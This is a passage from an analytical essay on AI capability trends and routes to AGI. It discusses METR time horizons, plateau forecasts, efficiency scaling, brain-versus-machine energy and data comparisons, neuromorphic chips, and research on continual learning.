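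METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to The Information's account of the results, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Progress was less impressive on work that needs judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

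Outside analysts have found the growth rate of METR's time horizons more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are almost no harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, just when reasoning models arrived, so METR's horizons in minutes are a poor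 guide to how much changed at that point. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, they got almost the same curve as METR, and they do not dispute the exponential growth.

Data from real work show more modest gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of the tasks agents at OpenAI can complete with 80% success has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

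The choice of success rate could explain much of this disagreement. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate it doubles every five months, which is close to METR's pace, though from a much lower level. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two success rates a month are too few for a precise estimate, and OpenAI's staff may have given agents harder tasks as the models improved. Still, agents seem to have become much better at long research tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

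### Forecasts of a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve reached its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. METR had estimated horizons of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August, so the halfway point was roughly two hours and the ceiling should be around four hours.

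The preprint is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 14.5 hours, which the March correction lowered to about 12. Part of the difference between this estimate and the curve's ceiling comes from METR's change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate to about three hours, but raising the ceiling in proportion still gives less than six. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The simple curve failed within months, even allowing for the wide error ranges.

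It failed partly because of how Ge and colleagues fitted it. They minimised squared errors in the horizons, while METR fits the horizons' logarithms. With their method, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as one on a two-minute horizon, so a few recent models determine nearly the whole curve. METR avoids logistic fits, partly because early data barely constrain the ceiling. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

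Their other model speaks directly to whether progress has passed from one curve to another. It treats a model's horizon as the product of a base ability and a gain from reasoning:

h = γ1·b(d)·(1 + γ2·r(d))

Here d is the release date, b and r are separate S-curves for base ability and reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 are fitted constants. For models without reasoning, r is zero. The fit put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Under this fit, total progress would stay close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then flatten.

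That forecast has also done badly. Doubling GPT-5's 137 minutes every seven months gives a little under seven hours in July 2026. Mythos had passed that by May, and METR's November update found no sign of flattening. But the idea behind the model could still be right despite the poor fit, because a different ceiling or a third ingredient would delay the plateau.

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is the product of several ingredients that each follow an S-curve, with evenly spaced midpoints. Each ingredient grows exponentially until about its midpoint and then adds little further growth. With three equally fast ingredients, the growth rate falls from three units to two, then one, then zero. A fixed set of ingredients therefore produces slowing growth. METR's trend instead sped up, from a doubling every seven months to one about every four.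 If the multiplicative model is right, a new ingredient must have been added or an existing one must have started to improve faster.

### A wall on one benchmark

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, went further, concluding from a fixed curve that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI. He plotted models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, against training compute, and treated 90% as a stand-in for AGI. His sigmoid reaches 90% at about 10^25 FLOP and 95% at 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and approaches a limit near 95%.

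Shukla's curve is weakly supported. He anchored it to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and took its exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues, calling it the exponent for compute. In their formula, 0.34 is α, the exponent for model size. When developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, the exponent for compute is αβ/(α + β), where β is the exponent for data. This gives about 0.15, well below his uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42.

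His numbers also conflict with one another. By his figures, accuracy at 10^25 FLOP rises by 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, and this rate falls by a factor of 3.6 with each further tenfold increase. The gains beyond 90% then add up to 12/ln(3.6), or about 9 points, which implies a limit near 99%, not the 95% he gives.

Later results on MMLU-Pro could hardly refute the forecast, because a test with a maximum of 100% leaves little room above 90%. The curve also puts Claude 4.1 at about the AGI threshold, which suggests that the threshold is a poor marker of AGI. Scores on measures with more room kept rising. The best score on Epoch AI's index went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and METR's time horizons grew from hours to about a working week. Shukla was probably right that MMLU-Pro had little left to measure, but that was a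 limit of the test. He also expected researchers to respond to limits on scale by finding other ways to improve models.

### Why scaling needs efficiency

A power law can also continue while becoming too expensive to follow. In the March 2026 paper that introduced "logical compute", Lu separates the operations in a scaling law from the energy needed to perform them:

energy = logical compute / efficiency

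Efficiency here combines gains from chips, lower-precision arithmetic, architecture and software. If the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−κ), where C is compute, halving it takes 2^(1/κ) times as much compute. With a fixed energy budget, efficiency must therefore double 1/κ times.

Lu uses κ = 0.063 as an illustration, which gives about 16 doublings. The published Chinchilla constants imply an exponent of 0.154, for which 6.5 doublings would be enough. If efficiency doubled every two years, as in a typical version of Moore's law, 16 doublings would take 32 years and 6.5 would take 13.

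Lu also calculates how compute builds up when the energy supply is the same every year. If efficiency doubles β times a year, the reducible loss after t years, as a fraction of its starting value, is

X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2))^(−κ)

With κ = 0.063, ten years without efficiency gains would lower the reducible loss by 14%. Doubling efficiency every two years would lower that loss by 25%, and doubling it every 16 months would lower the loss by 31%. The 16-month figure is a published estimate of how quickly algorithms doubled their efficiency at matching AlexNet between 2012 and 2019. Lu also cites a 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of running a model of a given ability, or about four doublings a year, but cautions that the two figures measure different things.

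The title of the paper, *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, is true only once budgets stop growing, because until then developers can buy more energy and chips, as they have done for years. Still, the argument shows that a smooth scaling law can depend on a long series of inventions that don't appear in it. Lu counts sparse architectures among these inventions, as more efficient ways to follow the existing law. A change that alters the exponent, as the move from LSTMs to transformers may have done, produces a different law and so doesn't fit this description.

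### One technology or several?

Today's reasoning models still need pretraining, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. The quality of that model also still matters, since a larger one reached the same pass rate with a sixth of the compute. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning has not replaced pretraining in the way that transistors replaced vacuum tubes or transformers replaced LSTMs, because neither of those newer technologies needed the one it replaced.

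The timing also gives little support for a sudden switch from one curve to another. The break in Epoch AI's index came about five months before o1 was released. The estimated date of the break could easily be wrong by that much, but better data or cheaper training may also have contributed. Greenblatt observed that large increases in reinforcement learning brought no large jumps, which suggests a gradual change. This evidence is weak, however, because a new technology that takes over before the old one slows need not leave a pause in the overall trend.

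A better test would give successive pretrained models the same reinforcement learning and the same test-time compute. If newer models gained almost nothing over older ones while overall progress continued, that progress would be coming from the later stages. If they kept gaining, pretraining would still be contributing. Public data isn't enough to answer this question, because few leading models released since o1 lack reasoning. Ge and colleagues' estimate of the inflection in base ability therefore depends heavily on older models and on the curve they chose to fit.

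The answer depends largely on how broadly the technology is defined. If it is a single pretraining recipe, progress has clearly passed to other methods. If it covers transformer language models with reinforcement learning and test-time compute, the change happened within the same technology, and the trend has continued or sped up. This record is a reason to expect that developers can extend the recipe again. It is much weaker evidence that they could replace the transformer without a delay, because none of the additions since 2020 required replacing it.

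## What does the brain's energy efficiency show about other routes to AGI?

The human brain is not a transformer, and it is the one system that everybody accepts as generally intelligent. It runs on about 20 watts, while a single processor of the kind used for large AI models draws several hundred, and a data centre may hold many thousands of them. Some people conclude that today's technology is the wrong one and that AGI will come from something more like a brain. Their argument has four steps:

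1. The brain has general intelligence and uses about 20 watts.
2. General intelligence is therefore physically possible at that power.
3. So a technology far more efficient than today's exists to be found.
4. AGI will come from that technology.

The first two steps are sound. Metabolic measurements support the figure of 20 watts, and anything that exists is possible. The brain needs a body to keep it alive, but the whole body uses only about 100 watts.

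Before concluding from the brain's efficiency that a much better technology is there to be found, we need to know how much more efficiently the brain does the same work as today's AI, and whether people could build whatever makes it more efficient. Brains grow from cells, and nobody knows how to manufacture one. Even if engineers could eventually match the brain, a more wasteful technology could reach AGI first. Mine owners bought the first practical steam engines even though they wasted about 99% of the energy in their coal.

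### Energy for the same work

Watts measure how fast a system uses energy, not how much it gets done, so *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review from Argonne National Laboratory, compares the energy used per word. People converse at about 200 words a minute, and a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, or 6 joules a word. The 12 language models in the comparison, running on recent Nvidia processors, used clearly less energy per word.

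That calculation assumes two tokens per word. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is closer to 1.3, which would lower the models' figure further. The brain also handles sight, hearing and the running of the body while a person talks, but Olin-Ammentorp counts all of the brain's energy use because it can't switch those activities off.

A weakness of the comparison is that words differ in value. A person may think for an hour before saying one useful sentence, and a small language model can produce nonsense with very little energy. Energy per solved problem is a better measure, and *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs Across Benchmarks* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports it for 86 models with public parameters. Among models that scored above 80% on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, each correct answer took between 1.5 and 50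 watt-hours (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules).

Human contestants get three hours for 15 problems. A 20-watt brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time, so a contestant who solves 12 problems uses 5 watt-hours per correct answer, or 25 if we count the whole body. The most efficient models used less energy per correct answer than the contestant's brain, and the least efficient used ten times as much as the brain. These figures for the models cover only the graphics processors. Yang and Armour cite measurements from Google in which the total energy for serving a model was about 1.7 times what the active processors used. At that ratio, the models' range would be 2.6 to 85 watt-hours, which still includes both human figures.

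Models of similar ability differ more from one another in energy use than the typical model differs from a person. In one comparison across seven benchmarks, an IBM Granite model used about 27 times as much energy as a Google Gemma model and scored slightly lower. Turning on reasoning raised energy use about 3.7-fold on average. Developers could save a lot of energy without any new technology by choosing existing models more carefully and running them more efficiently.

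Olin-Ammentorp also compares the energy used per basic operation, counting each signal that crosses a synapse (a connection between two neurons) as one multiplication. The brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, and an average neuron fires 0.7 times a second. That gives 70 to 700 trillion synaptic operations a second, or 3.5 to 35 trillion a second per watt. Most of the 170 AI processors in a published survey fell below the lower figure, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded it. If the trend continues, a digital multiplication could take no more energy than a synaptic operation within about a decade.

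This comparison is crude. A synapse releases its chemicals partly at random and changes strength over time, so it may do more than a multiplication, or some of its activity may be useless. But on this measure the brain is perhaps ten times as energy-efficient as good current hardware, a far smaller gap than comparing its 20 watts with a data centre's power use suggests.

### Why the machines need company

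Language models achieve their low energy per word only by serving many people at once. To produce a token, a processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and this often takes more time than the arithmetic. Operators therefore group requests into batches and use each fetch for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E(b) = (mb + k)/b = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy that each request needs for itself, and k is the energy for loading the parameters, which the whole batch shares.

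A model with 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 100 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 reads its main memory at up to 3.3 terabytes a second, so loading the parameters once takes about 0.03 seconds of processor time, split between two chips because one is too small to hold them. At the chip's rated 700 watts, that is about 21 joules per token, or 42 joules per word. Serving a single user would take seven times as much energy as a human speaker uses. When 50 users share each loading of the parameters, fetching them takes less than 1 joule per word. Very large batches save little more energy and make everyone wait longer.

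The brain answers quickly and uses little energy, even though it handles only one conversation at a time. It doesn't have to fetch connection strengths from a separate memory, because each synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it. This advantage over today's chips matters most for a robot or a phone that works alone. It matters much less in a data centre, where thousands of users, or thousands of copies of one model working on a research problem, can provide enough requests to fill the batches.

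The brain also stores far more in one place than a single processor does. At an estimated 4.7 bits per synapse, it would hold 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest processor in Olin-Ammentorp's survey has 288 gigabytes, so the brain holds roughly 200 to 2,000 times as much. Engineers can link processors to make up the difference, but moving data between memory and processor uses energy.

By Jacob Cannell's estimates in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the brain's physical limits, a graphics processor would use about 3 kilojoules to read the parameters of a brain-sized network once. At 100 readings a second, that is 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the brain's power. He calculated that one graphics processor from 2021 had enough computing power to run such a network but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About 1,000 processors together would have enough memory, and they could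 run about 1,000 copies of the network at once.

This comparison is the most favourable to the brain, but it assumes a machine with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. The largest language models have more than a trillion parameters, around 1% of the lower estimate for synapses, and can already do much of what people do. Nobody knows how many parameters AGI requires.

### The cost of learning

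A 20-watt brain uses about 4.4 megawatt-hours in 25 years. Because people learn by moving about and gathering information, Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body at 100 watts, which raises the total to 22 megawatt-hours. Training a language model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes about as much energy. The largest training runs in the review used thousands of megawatt-hours.

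Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took 30.84 million hours of processor time on chips rated at 700 watts, or about 21,600 megawatt-hours. That much energy would sustain roughly 1,000 people, or 4,900 brains alone, for 25 years. The energy figure excludes cooling and failed experiments, and developers have since run larger training jobs.

The electricity was a minor expense. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour it would have cost about $2.2 million, while renting the chips at $2 an hour each would have cost about $62 million. A developer who can afford the chips can usually afford the electricity, though the local grid may not be able to supply enough of it.

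Unlike a trained person, a trained model can also be copied. If 10 million people use the Llama model, the energy used to train it comes to about 2.2 kilowatt-hours per user. If copies of the model could do the work of more than 1,000 people, training it would have taken less energy than those people used while growing up. But a model that answers a few questions for someone has not done the work of a 25-year-old, and developers often replace their models within a year or two. People also keep learning while they work, whereas a model with frozen parameters needs another round of training.

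Whether to count evolution's computation in the human total depends on the question. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalls an estimate from around 2006 that all brains before modern humans had performed some 10^43 operations. Training the Llama model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If we include evolution, machines have learned with far less computation than humans.

Whether to count evolution when comparing brains with AI depends on the purpose of the comparison. Evolution doesn't add to what it takes to educate one more person, because it has already happened. It is relevant to how hard it is to discover a design for intelligence, but then so are the decades of computer science, the discarded models and the lives of the people who wrote the training text. Much of evolution also went into solving problems other than general intelligence, such as digestion and flight.

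A child can't inherit a fully trained brain, because the genome is too small to store one. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte. The synapses hold at least 59,000 gigabytes by Olin-Ammentorp's estimate. Genes can supply a layout, some instincts and the brain's learning rules, but most of what an adult knows has to come from experience. A developer looking for a better technology would most want those learning rules.

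### Words heard and words read

Children learn to talk from far less language than large language models are trained on. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized datasets, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is about 700 billion words at two tokens a word, or at least 7,000 times as many. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 78,000 times as many words as a child hears.

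This is a difference in sample efficiency, which is separate from the energy efficiency of hardware. The energy needed for training is

energy = words × operations per word ÷ operations per joule

Training would use less energy with a chip that does more operations per joule, or with a way of learning that needs fewer words. Only the second would also help with tasks for which little data exists.

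Meta's run used thousands of times more energy than a child's brain uses in 13 years because it needed so many more words. The run used about 10 joules of processor energy for each word of training text. The child's brain uses about 8.2 billion joules over those 13 years, or at least 82 joules for each word heard. The machine therefore used less energy per word, even though its chips are probably less efficient per operation.

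The division understates the child's efficiency, because the child also spends those years learning to walk, recognise faces and do much else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that children have plenty of data. He calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to some 10^15 bytes, around 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. If vision supplies what children need, machines could learn from video instead of using a better learning method. But blind children also learn to speak and reason, so visual data can't fully explain how children learn.

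Games give a cleaner comparison because a person and a machine can learn from the same kind of experience. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for the board game Go, became stronger than any human player after training on 4.9 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, so AlphaGo Zero needed 45 times as many.

The brain is therefore better evidence for an undiscovered learning method than for an undiscovered kind of chip. Such a method might run on ordinary processors. It might also be an extension of the transformer, so even this evidence does not show that AGI requires a new technology.

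### Can the brain's computing power date AGI?

Forecasters have used the brain more often to estimate when AGI will arrive than to argue for a particular technology. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, around 2010. According to Yudkowsky, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to Moravec's date, but AI did not match people in 2010.

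Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made a more careful estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do;
- find a part whose function computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain;
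- use the brain's energy budget and the laws of physics to set an upper limit;
- infer its computing capacity from how much information its parts exchange.

He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and thought it less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. These are estimates of how much computation would be sufficient, and a cleverly designed machine might need less. He warned that matching the brain would also take enough memory and memory bandwidth, and that the software might be very hard to create. He wrote that even if his numbers were right, they would not imply that AI would match the brain soon.

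Carlsmith's figures also show how uncertain the efficiency comparison is. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at 16-bit precision and draws 700 watts. If the brain's work is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP a second, the chip is 35 times less efficient than the brain. But Carlsmith found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, so the chip could be anywhere from about three times more efficient to 3,500 times less efficient.

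His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work in a 2020 forecast of when somebody could afford to train a system that could transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the training would take from several "biological anchors", including the computation in one human lifetime and in all of evolution. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

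Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, written largely as imaginary conversations, rejects forecasting AGI from comparisons with the brain. In one conversation he asks whether, since the brain uses 20 watts, we should expect AGI once technology can supply a computer with 20 watts. The other speaker calls this absurd, and Yudkowsky replies that dating AGI by the brain's computation is no better. He argues that brains and computers use energy so differently that matching the wattage has no significance. In his view, they probably use computation very differently too, and forecasters overlook this only because they know less about how brains and computers use computation than about how they use energy.

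He also explains that to forecast the date of AGI, one would have to know how much computing power people will have, how well they will understand how to build minds, and how much computing power they will need at each level of understanding. Moravec could chart only available computing power. Evolution provides a single data point about the computing power required, and it is a process quite unlike engineering.

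One reply is that evolution works blindly, so if it could produce general intelligence with a certain amount of computation, competent engineers with the same amount might soon do so too. Yudkowsky has an imagined Moravec make this argument, and answers that by the same reasoning, supercomputers should by then have been much better at matching spiders' agility and vision.

At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second, a brain performs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 25 years. Training Chinchilla used three-quarters of that in 2022, and training the largest Llama 3.1 model used nearly 50 times the brain's total in 2024. Neither model was AGI by any common definition, so 25 years' worth of a brain's computation was not enough with the methods of the time. This evidence is weak, because the central estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction and AGI might depend less on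 years of learning than on methods. But it agrees with the comparison of words, which also suggests that the brain gets more out of its experience.

### Birds and engines

In the 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo argues that evolution makes organs complex, mysterious and efficient even when a crude design would do. Even if a simple neural network ten times the size of the brain would be generally intelligent, evolution would still have produced the brain we have, because a head ten times larger would need far more food and could not fit through the birth canal. The brain's efficiency is therefore almost no evidence that AGI is difficult to build by cruder means.

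Kokotajlo uses flight as an example. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have listed many things that birds did and machines could not, such as soaring for hours without flapping. Kokotajlo collected data on engines and found that people achieved powered flight at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio. Early aircraft were much less energy-efficient than birds. He argues that if engines had been 100 times more powerful for their weight, even a very clumsy design would have flown.

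He suggested that the equivalent of engine power for AI might be the size of a network and the length of its training. Once these matched a human brain and a human lifetime, the remaining details might take only a few years to work out. He called flight weak evidence for this because it is a single example. Today's models meet his milestone on only some measures. Their training computation exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate for a human lifetime, but they have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

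The history of flight can also support the case for studying the brain. *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, an essay that compares AI to aircraft, points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time watching birds and developed models of lift from what they learned. They kept the wing but not the feathers or the flapping. If AI follows that pattern, researchers could borrow a principle from the brain, perhaps how it learns, without copying its energy use.

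Kokotajlo thinks a good argument from the brain has to show that AGI needs some property the brain has and that researchers won't soon find a way to supply it. The case that AGI needs the brain's energy efficiency is weak, because developers can buy more electricity. The case for data efficiency is stronger, because if a system learned much more slowly than people, the world might change before it mastered a job such as running a company, or it might make too many expensive mistakes while learning. Kokotajlo constructed a version of the data efficiency argument that he thought was good, but he hadn't checked its claims and wasn't yet persuaded.

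### How near is the brain to a physical limit?

If the brain were about as efficient as physics allows, engineers could never find a much more efficient technology, though they might still improve greatly on today's chips. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limits for its size, and that future AI hardware will have to resemble it.

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 0.02 electronvolts (3 × 10^−21 joules) at room temperature. Cannell argues that a practical switch needs about 50 times more, because with less energy random heat would flip it too often. He treats a synapse as an analog multiplier with roughly 8-bit precision, which needs around 100,000 charge carriers, and he adds the energy lost when signals travel along nerve fibres. He estimates that the synapses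 and the wiring each need between 0.1 and 1 watt, and that the brain actually uses about 10 watts.

Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after each signal. Physicists whom Carlsmith consulted also doubted that the brain was close to this minimum, known as Landauer's limit. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation came anywhere near it (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). David Wolpert observed that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020).

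Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "limit". A reply to Cannell, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, points out that thermodynamics does not require analog multiplication. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs to erase only 16 bits, which takes 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Physics also sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which discard the energy of each operation, and agreed that he should say so. Machines that recover that energy are possible in principle, but very few people are working on them and they may never be practical.

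Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that nerve fibres may already be about as thin as they can be. But this limit applies only to the size of one component, and a brain built from the thinnest possible fibres could still use them inefficiently.

Cannell's most useful estimate for choosing between routes to AGI may be that graphics processors use 10 to 100 times as much energy as their own practical minimum. If he is right, ordinary chips have some room to improve, but the energy needed to move data will eventually give designers a reason to build more brain-like hardware, which computes where it stores information, as synapses do. This would not prevent someone from building AGI on less efficient machines first.

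### What brain-like hardware has achieved

Engineers have worked since the 1980s on neuromorphic hardware, which imitates some features of the nervous system. Its artificial neurons often communicate in brief spikes and use little energy when inactive. Analog chips represent numbers as physical quantities, such as current, instead of strings of bits, and many do multiplication inside the memory that stores a model's parameters. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), most of them students and mentors on a course at the University of Georgia, say in a survey that neuromorphic systems could improve energy efficiency by orders of magnitude. The remaining problems they list include variation between devices, immature software, and difficulty with training and scaling up.

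Intel and IBM have published some of the best-known results:

| Hardware | What it ran | Result reported by its developers |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's analog memory chip, 2023 | A speech-recognition network with 45 million parameters, spread over five chips | Up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt, with accuracy close to that of ordinary software |
| Intel's Hala Point, 2024, built from 1,152 neuromorphic chips | Conventional neural networks with 8-bit numbers | More than 15 trillion operations a second per watt, without batching |
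| IBM's NorthPole, 2024, a brain-inspired digital chip | A language model with 3 billion parameters, spread over 16 cards | Less than a thousandth of a second per token, and 73 times the energy efficiency of the next-fastest graphics processor tested |
| Intel's Loihi 2, 2025, a neuromorphic chip | A language model with 370 million parameters, redesigned to avoid large matrix multiplications | Up to three times the speed and half the energy of transformers on a small graphics processor |

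The efficiencies of 12.4 and 15 trillion operations fall within Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain. Manufacturers usually count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Counting each pair as one would halve the figures, but they would still fall within the range. Several kinds of chip may therefore already match the brain in energy per operation.

Neuromorphic systems are much further from matching the brain's size. Hala Point has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, about a thousandth of the lower estimate for the brain, and draws up to 2,600 watts. It uses about 100,000 times as much power per synapse as the brain, although Intel says it can run its neurons 20 times faster. The language models in these tests were also much smaller than the leading ones, and their developers had trained them on conventional processors. The results therefore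 concern the energy needed to run a trained model, and today's technology compares well with the brain on that measure when operators can batch requests.

Cheaper hardware of this kind could even prolong the present approach. NorthPole ran an ordinary language model, so a larger version would let companies serve their existing models for less money. Hala Point and Loihi 2 might help a rival approach more, because they are better suited to spiking networks than graphics processors are.

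Olin-Ammentorp concludes that neuromorphic engineers should spend less effort on making multiplication more efficient, which the chip industry is already doing, and more on dense, inexpensive memory built into processors and on hardware that learns while it works. A low-power chip that could keep learning from a few examples for a single user would do something data centres do badly, but none of the four results in the table demonstrates such a chip.

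## Do current models lack something that AGI needs?

The comparison with the brain suggested that people's main advantage over today's models is a better way of learning. Several prominent researchers agree, and some have founded companies to build systems that learn differently. Most of the gaps they identify concern one of four abilities: learning after release, learning from little experience, predicting events in the physical world, and applying abstract rules reliably to new problems. If they are right about any of these, a language model's loss could fall almost to its lowest possible value while the model still lacked that ability.

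### Learning after release

Although a language model's parameters are frozen after training, it can still use its context, the text it can process at once. If a user explains a new programming tool, the model can apply the explanation later in the conversation, but loses it when the conversation ends or when the software condenses a long conversation to make room. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, does not count this as learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he rejects the idea that a system could have a PhD's expertise if it "doesn't learn at all anymore".

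Adjusting the parameters further, the obvious remedy, can damage what a model has already learned. Suppose a model has two parameters, one for each feature, and predicts by adding the parameters of the features present. Feature A has a parameter of 5, which is correct, and feature B, which is new, has a parameter of 0. The right answer for an example with both features is 9, so the prediction is 4 too low. Ordinary training raises both parameters equally, to 7 and 2. The model now gets the new example right but predicts 7 instead of 5 for feature A alone. In a large network, a single update can cause many such errors on things the network learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

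Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He would give every parameter its own step size, which the system learns as it goes. If A's step size is close to zero, nearly all of the correction goes to B, whose parameter rises to about 4, and the system keeps the old answer. He would combine this with continual backpropagation, a training method that keeps adding new units with random parameters so the network always has new features to build on.

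The published evidence for continual backpropagation concerns a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. In the preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Sutton and his colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. Continual backpropagation largely prevented the decline. But the networks were small, the researchers did not fit a scaling law, and a network that remains able to learn new tasks can still forget old ones.

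Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to develop these methods. Javed doubts that anyone could add them to an existing model, because the step sizes have to be learned together with everything else. A developer would need to train a new foundation model from scratch.

Jerry Tworek came to a similar view after years of trying to scale reinforcement learning at OpenAI, where in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive the following year. In an interview reported by the Chinese technology site 机器之心 in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), he said he changed his mind because reinforcement learning had made models better at tasks their developers defined in advance, but not at adapting to other tasks. When a model fails at something new, it doesn't learn the task by itself, so people collect examples and train it again.

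Tworek sees two existing ways to adapt a released model. Putting information into the context is quick and flexible but doesn't last, while further training lasts but needs a lot of data and risks making the model forget what it has already learned. He and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, founded Core Automation to look for a third way, in which the architecture includes a method of learning. They think the new architecture could keep parts of the transformer.

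Sara Hooker, who wrote the "hardware lottery" essay, now runs Adaption Labs, which is building models that keep learning from new data and use less computation on easy questions. Some of the company's methods change a model's behaviour without retraining, such as by altering how it chooses its next word. In The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), Hooker says that "Scaling laws are broken now" and that the transformer architecture is dead.

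Her argument is narrower than those words suggest. Asked about Dario Amodei's view that pretraining still brings gains, Hooker replied that even if it does, nobody will make their model four times larger next year. She was talking about what developers will pay for, not whether the scaling law still holds. She also considers reinforcement learning and test-time compute promising, so she doesn't reject today's approach entirely.

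The main reply to all three is that a model may not need to change its own parameters. It can write notes to a file and search them later, and its developer can retrain it from time to time. Javed acknowledges that Cursor, a code editor company, already updates one of its models with data from its users. He objects that each update needs a large batch of data from many users, so one person can't teach the model one thing.

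How far notes can replace learning probably depends on the skill. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk, but over two or three years learn to walk again by watching their feet. Written notes would hardly help with that, though they may be enough for remembering how a company files its expenses.

### Learning from little experience

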